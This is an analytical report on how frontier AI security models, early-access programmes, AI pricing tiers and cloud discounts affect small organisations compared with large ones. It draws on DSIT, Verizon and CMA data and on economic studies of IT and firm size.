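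Verizon does not split these figures by size. They come from organisations whose systems are scanned for vulnerabilities, so the smallest firms are probably missing. DSIT asked businesses whether they had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Overall, 34% did, compared with 56% of those with 50 to 249 employees and 73% of larger ones. Since most UK businesses have fewer than ten employees, their figure must be close to 34%. Some of them may still patch quickly without a policy, and a shop whose laptops update automatically could easily be ahead of a bank that tests every patch first.

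The table shows some of DSIT's other results by number of employees. The survey excludes sole traders.

| Share of UK businesses that | 1–9 | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave staff security training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Reviewed security risks from direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Had an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
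| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Noticed a cyber crime against them in the past year | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |

The last two rows make small firms look safer, but DSIT warns that they may simply notice fewer attacks. The breach figures also include failed attempts, and most are phishing, in which attackers send staff fraudulent messages.

Only 3% of businesses with fewer than ten employees had someone in an IT job looking after security. In those with 10 to 49 employees, the person responsible was most often an office manager. *Cyber risk in 2026* (Moschetta and Winslow, 2026) reports similar gaps from a World Economic Forum survey of executives and experts, in which 46% of small organisations said they lacked security expertise, compared with 29% of large ones. The figures were higher for the public sector (57%) and non-governmental organisations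 (51%). The article does not give the size cutoff between small and large.

### The extra work

Early access adds to the number of fixes these people have to handle. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month from the thirteen Glasswing members he studied. Suppose that a tenth of these affect a small organisation's software and that the office manager spends half an hour on each, reading the notice, checking the version and installing the fix. The monthly load is then

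470 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 23.5 hours

or about three working days.

Hardly any small office installs each fix separately, because Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into a monthly update and browsers update themselves. If the 47 relevant fixes arrive in five downloads and each takes half an hour of attention, the load falls to two and a half hours. An organisation that cannot install everything can also start with the flaws that attackers already use. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 of these to deal with in a year, which would take eight hours at half an hour each. But a flaw enters the catalogue of such flaws only after attacks have begun.

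So 23.5 hours is far too high for an office with ordinary laptops and hosted software. It is more realistic for an organisation that runs its own servers or old programs, because somebody has to test each update first in case it breaks something else. Small software companies also have to handle reports about flaws in their own code. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the number of people who can check such reports does not grow when AI produces more of them, and some reporting programmes have closed as a result.

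### What a published fix tells attackers

Attackers can also learn from a published fix how to attack anyone who has not installed it. The standard example is the WannaCry attack of 2017, which used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The first public demonstration of an exploit came about a month after the patch, so anyone who updated in that first month was protected from the attacks that followed. WannaCry still hit hundreds of thousands of computers, severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

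Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, was breached the same year. In March it learned of a flaw in a common web component and patched its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax did not notice until the end of July. By then the attackers had taken records on about 148 million Americans. Murphy and Stone point out that an audit had warned Equifax years earlier that it had no accurate list of its own systems.

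Whether a fix leaves an organisation safer depends on how long it takes to install. Let *q* be the chance in any month that attackers find and use a flaw against the organisation while it is still secret, and *p* the chance that they use it once the fix is public and the organisation has not installed it. If the flaw would otherwise have stayed in the software for *T* months, and the organisation takes *d* months to patch, its total risk is roughly *qT* without the fix and *pd* with it. The organisation gains if

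*d* < *T* × *q*/*p*

Nobody has measured *q* or *p*, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a flaw would otherwise have lasted two years. If publication makes attacks ten times as likely, an organisation gains as long as it patches within about 73 days, which is longer than Verizon's median of 43 days. If attacks become thirty times as likely, the limit is about 24 days. In Verizon's data, 35% of the exploited flaws were still open 28 days after detection. If attacks become a hundred times as likely, the limit is about a week, when between 60% and 70% of those flaws were still open.

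AI raises *p* because it shortens the time between a fix and a working exploit. While building a benchmark, either Murphy or Stone used Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the software's public change history to exploit several serious flaws within hours. That model was much weaker than the open-weight GLM-5.3, which later turned Mozilla's fixes into exploits. A fix can also lead attackers to similar flaws nearby. In 2025, days after Microsoft patched its file-sharing product SharePoint, Chinese state hackers began using a related flaw that the patch had not covered.

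But AI also raises *q*. Now that anyone can download a model comparable to Mythos 5, a secret flaw is less likely to stay secret, so leaving it unfixed is a worse option than it was in 2017. On balance, I expect organisations that update automatically to gain from the surge of fixes, while those that take months to update could easily lose.

### Passwords and settings

Better code doesn't help much when an attacker has the password. In Verizon's analysis of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, 38% of small victims had compromised login details. Another 29% had unpatched flaws in edge devices, the equipment that connects an office to the internet. Suppliers such as SonicWall could reduce that 29% by issuing updates, if their customers install them.

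Attackers got in through a software flaw in 26% of breaches at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. That is a rough upper limit on the share of breaches that finding more flaws could prevent, although about half of the breaches fall outside Verizon's three main categories and flaws may explain some of those. The real benefit is probably well below that limit, because many of the flaws are old. Of the catalogued flaws that attackers use almost every day, 80% received their CVE number before 2024. Victims of these older flaws needed someone to install a patch that had probably existed for a long time.

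Sophos, a security company, surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack. Its report, *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), found that for the first time in three years, exploited flaws were not the most common cause. Verizon's data, which cover breaches of all kinds, put them first. The two samples differ too much to show which cause is most common, but in both, a patch would not have stopped a large share of the attacks.

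Suppliers can still help with passwords. Venture in Security's *Lifting the world out of the cybersecurity poverty* recommends that they require customers to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. DSIT found some form of this at 43% of businesses with fewer than ten employees and 90% of those with 250 or more. Some suppliers do not offer it. A medium-sized UK retailer or wholesaler bought a customer database without it, although its IT contact had raised the problem beforehand.

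Wrong settings last even longer than missing patches. When Verizon looked at the cloud accounts of third-party suppliers, it took almost eight months for half of the weak passwords and wrong permissions to disappear. A supplier's small clients usually cannot see or correct these settings. Stricter defaults would help, and suppliers do not need a frontier model to introduce them.

### Software from makers nobody admitted

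*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog a week after Glasswing began, argues that language models work best on material that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects and major browsers. It accepts that giving the makers of such software access first was sensible. But industrial control systems, medical devices, regional banking software and older embedded systems look quite different, so Mythos Preview was probably least able to find flaws in them without expert help. Few of their makers were among the first 50 organisations.

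An attacker who already understood hospital equipment could use the model to search for flaws that Anthropic's engineers would not recognise. The essay therefore called for academics and specialists in these fields to get access alongside the large vendors.

This argument is plausible, but the essay includes no test of Mythos on such software. Anthropic has since widened access, which solves part of the problem. But a small manufacturer of, say, laboratory equipment may still have no security staff to apply for access, or to use the model if approved.

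Even a flaw in common software can be hard to fix inside specialised products. Heartbleed, a flaw found in the OpenSSL encryption library in 2014, had a simple fix, and ordinary web servers received it quickly. But many makers of industrial controllers and network equipment had built OpenSSL into their products, and their customers had to wait weeks for each maker to rebuild and test its software. If the maker had gone out of business, its customers never got the fix. An early-access programme that includes OpenSSL's developers can't get a fix to those customers.

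Buyers may also be unable to update their software. One large manufacturer told DSIT that its machines depend on old software that would fail the Cyber Essentials requirements. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that operators of critical infrastructure find patching especially difficult. She called it a "huge, open question" how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit.

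Water systems face most of these difficulties, and many are small. Verizon's data groups them with power and gas companies as utilities, which had 597 confirmed breaches. Spying was a motive in 71% of these and money in 36%, while at small organisations overall the motive was almost always money. A utility therefore cannot rely on being too poor to be worth attacking. Verizon does not separate small utilities from large ones.

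### Below the cybersecurity poverty line

Wendy Nather, a security specialist, introduced the idea of a security poverty line in a 2013 conference talk. An organisation below it cannot afford, or cannot run, the protection it needs. The line varies between organisations, because a clinic with patient records needs more protection than a bakery of the same size. Small firms also spread the cost over fewer people. Venture in Security cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that they pay three to five times as much per employee as larger companies for some security tools.

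Venture in Security doubts that security will "trickle down" from large companies through the demands they make on suppliers. It argues that small organisations most need somebody to do basic work such as patching and setting up a password manager. Many security specialists find this work dull and prefer to work for large firms. The UK figures on Cyber Essentials suggest that customer pressure has some effect, but 12% of small businesses is still a low share.

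Murphy and Stone describe a related idea, the "trailing-edge organisation", which invests little in security, depends on old software and is slow to change. Leading-edge organisations, such as the big technology companies, take the risk seriously and can act on it quickly. Size alone does not separate the two, since Murphy and Stone use Equifax, which had a security executive and regular audits, as an example of the trailing edge.

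Like Ee and Kraprayoon, they expect cheaper attacks to expose organisations that skilled attackers used to ignore. They reason that a criminal attacks when the expected takings exceed the cost. Suppose an attack on a small firm would bring in $500 on average but needs $1,000 worth of a skilled person's time. The firm is safe, however bad its security. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the firm becomes worth attacking, although nothing about it has changed.

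Neglecting security has often been a reasonable risk. In DSIT's survey, the median business that had suffered a breach or attack put the cost of its most disruptive one at £0, and only the worst 5% of cases at micro and small firms cost £4,000 or more. But losses can be much larger. Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026) reports that the most extreme 2.5% of breaches cost small and medium-sized businesses more than 7% of their revenue.

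The 2025 data are mixed on whether criminals are turning to smaller targets. Verizon found that about 96% of ransomware victims of known size had fewer than 1,000 employees, but well over 99% of firms are that small, so a large company was many times more likely to be a victim than a small one. Ransomware's share of all breaches in Verizon's data rose from 44% to 48%, while the share of UK businesses reporting a ransomware attack to DSIT fell from 3% to 1%.

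There is better evidence that small firms cope worse once an attack begins. Sophos found that organisations with 100 to 250 employees were falling further behind larger ones at stopping ransomware before it locked their files. Most small businesses are far smaller than that, and Sophos sells protection to firms of that size, but the finding is consistent with the staffing figures.

Verizon also found that criminals mostly used AI for well-known techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed involved unusual techniques. This fits what Murphy and Stone's argument implies would happen at first, since cheaper versions of old attacks are most dangerous to organisations that never fixed the old weaknesses. If attacks on these organisations increase sharply, Murphy and Stone expect many of them to look for security staff at the same time, when there are already too few to hire.

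## How prices and usage limits differ by customer size

A small organisation that does not want to depend on its suppliers' fixes can use a frontier model itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish one price list for all customers but group them by how much they have spent. Customers in higher groups can send more work per minute and spend more per month, and the largest customers can reserve capacity and negotiate discounts. The AI companies keep those discounts private, so the best evidence comes from cloud computing, which the UK's competition authority has investigated in detail.

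### What a customer pays for

API customers pay separately for input (the text they send) and output (the text the model writes), and output costs more per token. At the current Mythos prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a security check that reads 100,000 tokens of code and writes a 5,000-token report costs $1: $0.80 for input and $0.20 for output.

OpenAI's restricted model costs more. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a software directory entry, lists it at $20 for input and $100 for output, so the same check costs $2.50. The general GPT-6 models cost much less.

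Customers can reduce their bills by caching, which means paying the company to keep a text ready for reuse. With GPT-6-Cyber, storing a text for 30 minutes costs $25 per million tokens, and each later use costs $2 instead of $20. Ten questions about the same 100,000 tokens of code cost $20 in input without caching and $4.30 with it. Many models also have a cheaper batch service for work that can wait, though GPT-6-Cyber does not. Any customer can use these discounts, but someone has to write the software to do it, and a heavy user saves enough to justify that work sooner.

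In April, the newsletter Price Per Token noted that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as Claude Opus 4.7, but its larger concern was who could buy the model at all. Until then, it argued, start-ups and individuals had used the same AI as large companies and were arguably quicker to take advantage of it. Fable 5 restored most of that equality in June. A small security firm with approval to use Mythos would pay about $200 a month for 200 checks, so price is now a minor obstacle.

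### Limits that rise with spending

Usage limits protect an AI company against fraud and stop one customer from crowding out the others. Companies usually set two kinds, a cap on monthly spending and a cap on tokens per minute. The table combines OpenAI's *Rate limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits* and the terms Google published in July for its Gemini models. The last column covers GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI and input to the Fable 5 models at Anthropic.

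| Company and tier | How a customer gets there | Monthly spending cap | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought in total | $500 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit | $5,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit | $200,000 | 40 million |
| Anthropic Start | Automatic | $500 | 0.5 million |
| Anthropic Build | Automatic, as use grows | $1,000 | 1.5 million |
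| Anthropic Scale | Automatic, as use grows | $200,000 | 4 million |
| Google Tier 1 | A billing account | $250 | Varies by model |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days after first payment | $2,000 | Varies by model |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days after first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | Varies by model |

The starting limits are generous for a small office. At Mythos prices, $500 a month covers 500 of the checks described above. A small software company could have Fable read 50 million tokens of code in 100 minutes on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, compared with about 13 minutes on the Scale tier. But some new customers begin in an Evaluation tier, whose lower limits Anthropic does not publish.

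OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ in how quickly a new customer can get higher limits. OpenAI gives its highest self-service limits to anyone who buys $500 of credit. According to Anthropic's help page, *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, a deposit doesn't raise a customer's limits, but customers can ask for more once they use half of their current limits. Google counts everything a customer has spent on its cloud, including storage and databases, so a company that has rented Google's servers for years can qualify for Tier 3 before it uses Gemini, while a start-up has to wait a month.

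The gap in usage limits between small and large customers has narrowed. The programmer Simon Willison recorded in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* that OpenAI raised its lowest paid tier's limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000, while the top tier stayed at 40 million. This cut the ratio between the two limits from more than 1,300 to 80. For Astra, the ratio is 40. Anthropic's Start tier now allows 2 million input tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, the same limit its top tier had when OpenAI made that change.

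The highest usage tiers have also become easier to reach. An old copy of OpenAI's terms in the forum thread *How to move up in Usage Tiers* shows five paid tiers. The highest required $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait, and still limited customers to $10,000 a month. Google wrote in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that it had lowered the spending required for its upper tiers and made upgrades automatic.

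A low cap can still hurt a small firm whose product runs on the model. In a forum post titled *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, the developer of the Starfilled Stories service complained that Google had blocked its image generation after $226.97 of spending in 20 days, just under the Tier 1 cap. The developer had met the Tier 2 conditions, and Google's billing page showed the upgrade, but the system that enforces the limits did not reflect it. This is a single complaint about what looks like a software fault. None of the three companies publishes how many small customers reach their limits or how long they wait for an increase.

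### Faster service and reserved capacity

Small customers can pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 is open to customers on the Start tier and above, and Google sells a priority service. By default, a customer can use Google's service for up to 30% of its ordinary limit, so the amount of priority service available also grows with past spending.

Reserved capacity is the clearest case of a product that small customers cannot buy. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* is available only to Enterprise customers, through the sales team. The customer buys a fixed amount of use per minute in advance, and OpenAI adds it to the customer's normal limits and keeps it available at times of peak demand. OpenAI gives the example of a $2-per-minute reservation. Over a 30-day month, that covers up to

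2 × 60 × 24 × 30 = $86,400

of use at list prices. A firm that used the model only for eight hours on 22 working days could use at most $21,120 of it, about a quarter. Reservations therefore suit companies whose demand continues day and night. The same page refers to how discounts apply to the reserved amount, which confirms that some customers have negotiated them, but the terms are private. Anthropic also sends customers who want committed capacity or custom limits to its sales team.

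The advantage matters most when chips are scarce. OpenAI's ordinary API customers can then get an overload error and have to try again later, while a customer with a reservation has capacity set aside. Nobody has published figures on how often small customers get these errors compared with large ones.

OpenAI advises customers already sending a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to 40 million takes about two and a half hours. This limit mostly affects big customers, because it doesn't apply to an office that never reaches a million tokens a minute.

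### Negotiated discounts in the cloud

Most large companies already buy computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, and have years of practice negotiating the price. Their usual contract is a committed-spend agreement. The *Committed spend agreements working paper* from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) defines this as a promise to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a percentage discount. Some providers give a discount only if the customer also keeps a large share of its work with them, and Computer Weekly gives 80% as an example.

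These agreements go mainly to larger customers, according to evidence in the CMA's *Appendix B*. AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all told the CMA that customers who spend a lot typically negotiate the price. Smaller customers can get public discounts by paying in advance or committing to a particular service for a fixed period.

Large customers also find it easier to make suppliers compete for their business. The CMA's *Appendix I* shows that only 7.5% of customers used at least two of the three biggest clouds in 2023, but these customers accounted for 40.8% of spending. On average, they spent about eight and a half times as much as customers that used only one. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year.

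The CMA's final decision, *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), concluded that committed-spend agreements do not harm competition in their current form, because other cloud providers can match them and still make a profit. This finding is about competition between providers such as AWS and Google. The investigation did not set out to decide whether a small retailer can compete with a large one that pays less for the same servers.

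Small customers depend more on list prices. The CMA found that some cloud services had become cheaper in recent years and others more expensive. Microsoft and AWS each had between 30% and 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, and for years both had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above the competitive level, UK customers would pay about £500 million more a year. By contrast, approved small firms got Anthropic's cuts to the Mythos list price without negotiating.

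### Charges for leaving and credits for arriving

Cloud providers have also charged customers for moving data out. These egress fees make it more expensive to switch providers or use two at once. The CMA found that the fees are highest, relative to total cloud spending, for smaller customers and those that store a lot of data.

The Startup Coalition (2025), which represents more than 4,000 young technology firms, told the CMA that the vast majority of UK start-ups pay no egress fees. Providers let customers move a certain amount of data out for free, and most start-ups stay below that limit. Both accounts can be true if the fees mainly affect established small firms with years of records rather than new firms with little data. But the coalition's evidence comes from conversations with its members, so it is weaker than the CMA's.

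The coalition was more worried about the remedy. It feared that providers would recover the lost fees from small customers, which it called "robbing Startup Peter to pay Corporate Paul". It also opposed any restriction on discounts, including volume discounts, because start-ups want cheap computing in whatever form they can get it.

Unlike volume discounts, start-up credits can let a new firm pay less than a large company for a while. Most of the cloud providers the CMA contacted give credits that reduce a customer's bill while it tries the service, and some run programmes specifically for new firms. The CMA judged that credits were not harming competition but might if they became larger, since smaller cloud providers cannot match them. The risk for a start-up is that when the credits run out, its software depends on one provider and the firm is probably still too small to negotiate.

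The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on how they treat customers. The CMA opted for voluntary commitments instead, and its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the two companies had offered by March. UK customers who leave a service can move their data free of charge for at least 180 days, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. Customers who use several clouds pay no more than it costs the provider to transfer the data. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* notes that these promises are not binding. But the companies also agreed to write the new egress terms into UK customers' contracts, which gives customers something to rely on.

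By October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and linked their data centres to Google's (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The CMA now wants both companies to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move software between clouds. It has not ruled out a full investigation (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026), and it asked developers to submit evidence on switching by 3 December (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

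Ending the fees may not change much, because a small firm with one IT person will not rewrite its software to save a few hundred pounds. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call ending them "benignly unproductive" and would rather lawmakers target how the largest providers bundle their products. The CMA's findings give them some support, because technical differences between clouds and a lack of transferable staff skills also keep customers from switching.

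### When competing firms pay different prices

A discount for a large buyer concerns only the buyer and seller unless the buyer competes with a firm that pays full price. Economists call this kind of pricing input price discrimination, where an input is something a firm buys to make its own product.

Michael Katz's *The Welfare Effects of Third-Degree Price Discrimination in Intermediate Good Markets* (1987) explains why large buyers tend to get better deals. In his model, a supplier sells an input to a chain of stores and to the local shops that compete with it. The chain can credibly threaten to make the input itself because it can spread the fixed cost over many stores. A local shop can't, so the supplier gives only the chain a discount. Society may be better off if the discount stops the chain from wastefully producing the input itself. But if the chain would have kept buying anyway,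 price discrimination can reduce total output and leave society worse off.

The parallel with AI is fairly close. A large company can threaten to run an open-weight model on its own machines, but an accounting firm with ten employees will not buy the 64 specialised chips that Kimi K3's developer recommends.

Patrick DeGraba's *Input Market Price Discrimination and the Choice of Technology* (1990) reaches the opposite result. In its model, buyers have no alternative supplier, and the supplier charges the more efficient firm a higher price because that firm can absorb it and still sell a lot. With two buyers and a straight-line demand curve, a firm that cuts its other costs by $1 per unit pays 50 cents more per unit for the input. If the supplier had to charge both firms the same price, the increase would be only 25 cents. Price discrimination therefore gives firms less reason to become more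 efficient. The cloud evidence fits Katz's model better, because large customers, who have alternatives, get the discounts.

Suppliers also have innocent reasons to offer volume discounts. They spend less per dollar of sales on contracts, billing and support when one customer buys a lot, and a customer's commitment to spend a fixed sum makes data centres easier to finance. The administrative savings are probably small for AI, because customers who sign up online with a credit card need no sales staff, while large customers often have an account team. The financing benefit could be substantial while computing capacity is scarce.

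How much a discount changes competition depends on what share of a firm's costs it affects. Suppose that two rivals make the same product, and each chooses its output while taking the other's as given. The price is 100 minus their total output. Each has a unit cost of 30, of which AI is 10. A firm with unit cost *c* whose rival has unit cost *r* then does best by producing

(100 − 2*c* + *r*)/3

and its profit is the square of that number. With equal costs, each produces 23.3 units and earns 544, and the price is 53.3.

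Now the AI company gives one firm a 20% discount, which cuts its unit cost to 28. That firm produces 24.7 units and its rival 22.7. The discounted firm's market share rises from 50% to 52.1%, and its profit rises 11.8% to 608. The rival's profit falls 5.6% to 514, although its own costs have not changed. About three quarters of the discounted firm's gain is savings on the units it was already producing. The rest comes from higher sales.

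The firms' customers gain a little, because the price falls to 52.7. The AI company's revenue from the two firms drops by 9%, so it would probably offer the discount only if it feared losing the buyer. If both firms got the discount, each would earn 5.8% more than at the start and neither would gain market share.

The table repeats the calculation with AI as a smaller or larger part of the same unit cost of 30.

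| AI cost per unit | Market share of the firm with the discount | Its profit | Its rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | +1.1% | −0.6% |
| 10 | 52.1% | +11.8% | −5.6% |
| 20 | 54.2% | +24.2% | −11.1% |

The first row is probably still too high for a bakery or a law office. The other rows are more plausible for firms that resell AI in some form, such as a start-up that sells a customer-service chatbot. The model also assumes identical products, so a small firm that offers something different would lose less.

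The cloud investigation provides the clearest documented case of competing buyers paying different prices. The CMA found that Microsoft can charge AWS and Google more for some software, such as Windows Server, than some of its own cloud customers pay. AWS and Google pass on at least part of the cost, so customers generally see them as more expensive places to run Microsoft software. The CMA concluded that this weakens competition. Microsoft has a stronger motive for charging different prices than the supplier in the example, because it competes with the firms it overcharges. In October, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. Stanciuc reports that the CMA wants to look early on at these licences and at whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot.

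### The fixed cost of qualifying

Qualifying for a discount or a restricted model can take work. TrustList lists four requirements for GPT-6-Cyber: approval for Daybreak Red, further approval for the model itself, single sign-on (one managed login for all of a firm's systems) and multi-factor authentication enforced across the organisation. A negotiated contract usually needs a legal review as well. Large companies mostly have these things already. In the UK government's survey, fewer than half of businesses with under ten employees had any form of multi-factor authentication.

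Much of this cost is the same whether a firm spends $6,000 on AI or $6 million. If qualifying costs *F* and brings a discount of *d*, the firm breaks even when its AI spending reaches *F*/*d*. For example, if the identity system, the lawyer and the security checks cost $20,000 together and the discount is 20%, the firm breaks even at $100,000 of AI spending.

| Spending on AI in the first year | Saving from a 20% discount | Result after the cost of qualifying |
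|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $1,200 | −$18,800 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | −$8,000 |
| $600,000 | $120,000 | +$100,000 |
| $6 million | $1.2 million | +$1.18 million |

The $20,000 qualifying cost is an assumption, because nobody has published what firms of different sizes pay to qualify. It probably rises somewhat with size, since a company with thousands of employees pays more for its identity system and its lawyers take longer. But a firm that qualifies once can use the result for several years, and spreading the cost over four years lowers the break-even point in the example to $25,000 a year.

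The fixed cost of qualifying for the discount also changes the competition between the two rivals, even though the AI company offers every firm the same terms. Suppose one rival is a chain that operates in ten towns, each with a market a tenth as large as the one in the example, and faces a different local firm in each. The discount is worth 6.4 to the chain in each town, or 64 in all, so the chain qualifies if doing so costs 40. Once it has, a local firm would gain only 6.2 from the discount and would also have to pay 40, so none of the ten applies, and each loses 5.6% of its profit.

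With a restricted model, a firm is paying for permission to do work that the public version refuses, so its AI bill matters less. A small testing firm that made an extra $15,000 of profit a year from Red Team Access would recover the $20,000 in 16 months. That is a reasonable investment if the AI company's terms stay the same for that long, but Anthropic changed its rules for approved users several times between April and December.

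## What cloud computing, earlier technologies and AI have done for small firms

Small firms can now buy most of the AI that large firms use, usually at a price they can afford. To benefit from it, they also have to find work for the model, reorganise that work and check the results. Economists studying earlier technologies found that large firms gained most from software they developed themselves, while young firms did well with rented computing. An AI subscription is closer to rented computing, but large firms are still ahead in using AI. Only a few experiments have measured what AI does for small firms.

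### Software that firms built for themselves

Since about 1980, the largest firms in many US industries have taken a growing share of sales, a trend economists call rising concentration. Bessen (2017), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, attributed much of the rise to proprietary software, which firms develop for their own use, such as a retailer's system for deciding what to stock in each shop. US firms were spending about $250 billion a year on such software, and the four largest firms in each industry gained most from it.

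The causation could also run the other way, since big firms can afford more software. Bessen therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside factor affecting how much software an industry uses but not affecting concentration in any other way. The result depends on finding such a factor, and nobody can fully prove that it has no other effect. National figures can also mislead. When a supermarket chain opens in fifty towns, national concentration rises, but shoppers in each town have one more shop to choose from.

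Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues suggest in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* that large firms gain more from IT because they can use software to copy their best routines across sites. Suppose a chain has three equally busy shops whose costs per sale are $10, $12 and $14. If software lets the other two copy the routines of the lowest-cost shop, the chain's average cost falls from $12 to $10. A firm with one shop has no other shop to copy from. In Census Bureau records on about 5,000 US firms, the researchers found that IT investment made firms larger, with sales growing faster than employment, and that larger firms benefited more. The sample is a tiny fraction of the roughly six million US firms with employees, so it provides little evidence on single-shop firms.

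Large firms can benefit more from a technology even when everyone pays the same price. Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, found in detailed French data that firms use relatively more IT as they grow. If IT makes up 1% of a small firm's costs and 3% of a large firm's, halving its price saves the small firm 0.5% of its costs and the large firm 1.5%, assuming neither buys more. In an earlier version of the paper, Lashkari and colleagues estimated that falling IT prices explained about half of the rise in French market concentration since 1990. That estimate depends on their model of how firms choose inputs being roughly right.

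IT has not always been linked to larger firms. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, a 1994 study of US industries, linked IT investment to a shift towards smaller ones. One explanation is that computers first made it easier to buy from outside suppliers, so firms stopped doing some work themselves, while later software made it easier to run many branches in the same way. Industry averages cannot confirm this, but the change of direction is a reason not to assume that AI will repeat the pattern of the last thirty years.

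Small firms can still use business software far less than large firms do after it has been on general sale for decades. The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind* reports Eurostat figures for 2025 showing that 89% of large EU firms and 41% of small ones used enterprise resource planning software, which handles a firm's orders, stock and accounts in one system. For business intelligence software, which analyses a firm's data, the figures were 69% and 11%. These gaps don't measure a loss to small firms, because a firm with twelve employees may not need either product.

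### The delay between buying and gaining

Factory electrification is the standard example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) points out that in 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply over the next decade.

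The first factories to switch to electricity often replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel, but giving each machine its own motor brought a larger gain, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in a cheaper single-storey building. Few owners would scrap a working steam plant and a sound building to do this, so many made the change only when they built new factories.

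Electricity also helped small workshops, which could buy power from a utility instead of installing a steam engine. Starting late mattered less than being willing to reorganise. The comparison with AI is loose, since a firm can change how it handles invoices much faster than it can replace a building.

Newer evidence on AI shows a similar but shorter delay. McElheran et al. (2025) used Census data for 2017 and 2021 to study AI in US manufacturing. Plants that adopted it became less productive at first, and the losses were largest at older businesses. Among plants that survived, earlier adopters grew faster later on, but this result leaves out the plants that did worst. The study also covered industrial AI built into production, and a law office that starts using a chat application has far less to disrupt.

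Brand, Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Firm Productivity and Learning in the Digital Economy*, measured learning directly by tracking the share of rented cloud capacity that firms used. Their data covered more than a billion rented cloud machines and nearly 100,000 firms. By this measure, new customers became 33% more productive in their first year and caught up with experienced customers within four years.

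These rates allow a rough estimate of what a head start in learning is worth. If a firm improves by 33% a year at a steady pace, then after nine weeks, the time between Project Glasswing's announcement and Fable 5, it has improved by

1.33^(9/52) − 1 ≈ 5%

A rival that starts nine weeks later therefore uses the technology about 5% less efficiently, and this gap shrinks as both firms approach the level of experienced users. Computing is also only a small part of most firms' costs. The estimate assumes that firms learn to use AI about as fast as they learned to use cloud machines, which nobody has shown.

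### What renting changed

According to the magazine Logic, Amazon began renting out computing in 2006 and presented it as a utility like water or electricity. Before that, a firm that wanted a website or a large database usually had to buy servers and hire someone to look after them. Owning servers was often cheaper in the long run, but a new firm doesn't know whether it will survive long enough to save money that way.

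Suppose a firm can buy a system that lasts five years for $50,000, or rent the same service for $15,000 a year until it closes. The table shows the expected cost of renting for firms with different chances of surviving each year. It ignores interest and assumes the system has no resale value.

| Chance of surviving each year | Expected cost of renting | Cost of buying |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $68,000 | $50,000 |
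| 80% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 70% | $42,000 | $50,000 |

In this example, buying makes more sense for an established firm and renting for a risky one. Renting also cuts the money needed in the first year from $50,000 to $15,000, which may matter more to a founder than the total cost over five years.

Jin and McElheran (2025), in *Economies Before Scale*, looked for this pattern in Census data on US manufacturing plants from 2006 to 2014. In an earlier draft, they reported that young plants that rented IT survived and grew at significantly higher rates, while investment in traditional IT equipment made them more likely to fail. In the published version, they add a trade-off that develops with age. Outside services give a young plant quick access to the newest technology, but ownership helps a firm build its own abilities over time.

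The main doubt is whether renting helped young plants survive, since well-run ones may be more likely both to rent and to survive. The study also covers the first years of cloud computing, when much of what plants rented was ordinary IT outsourcing.

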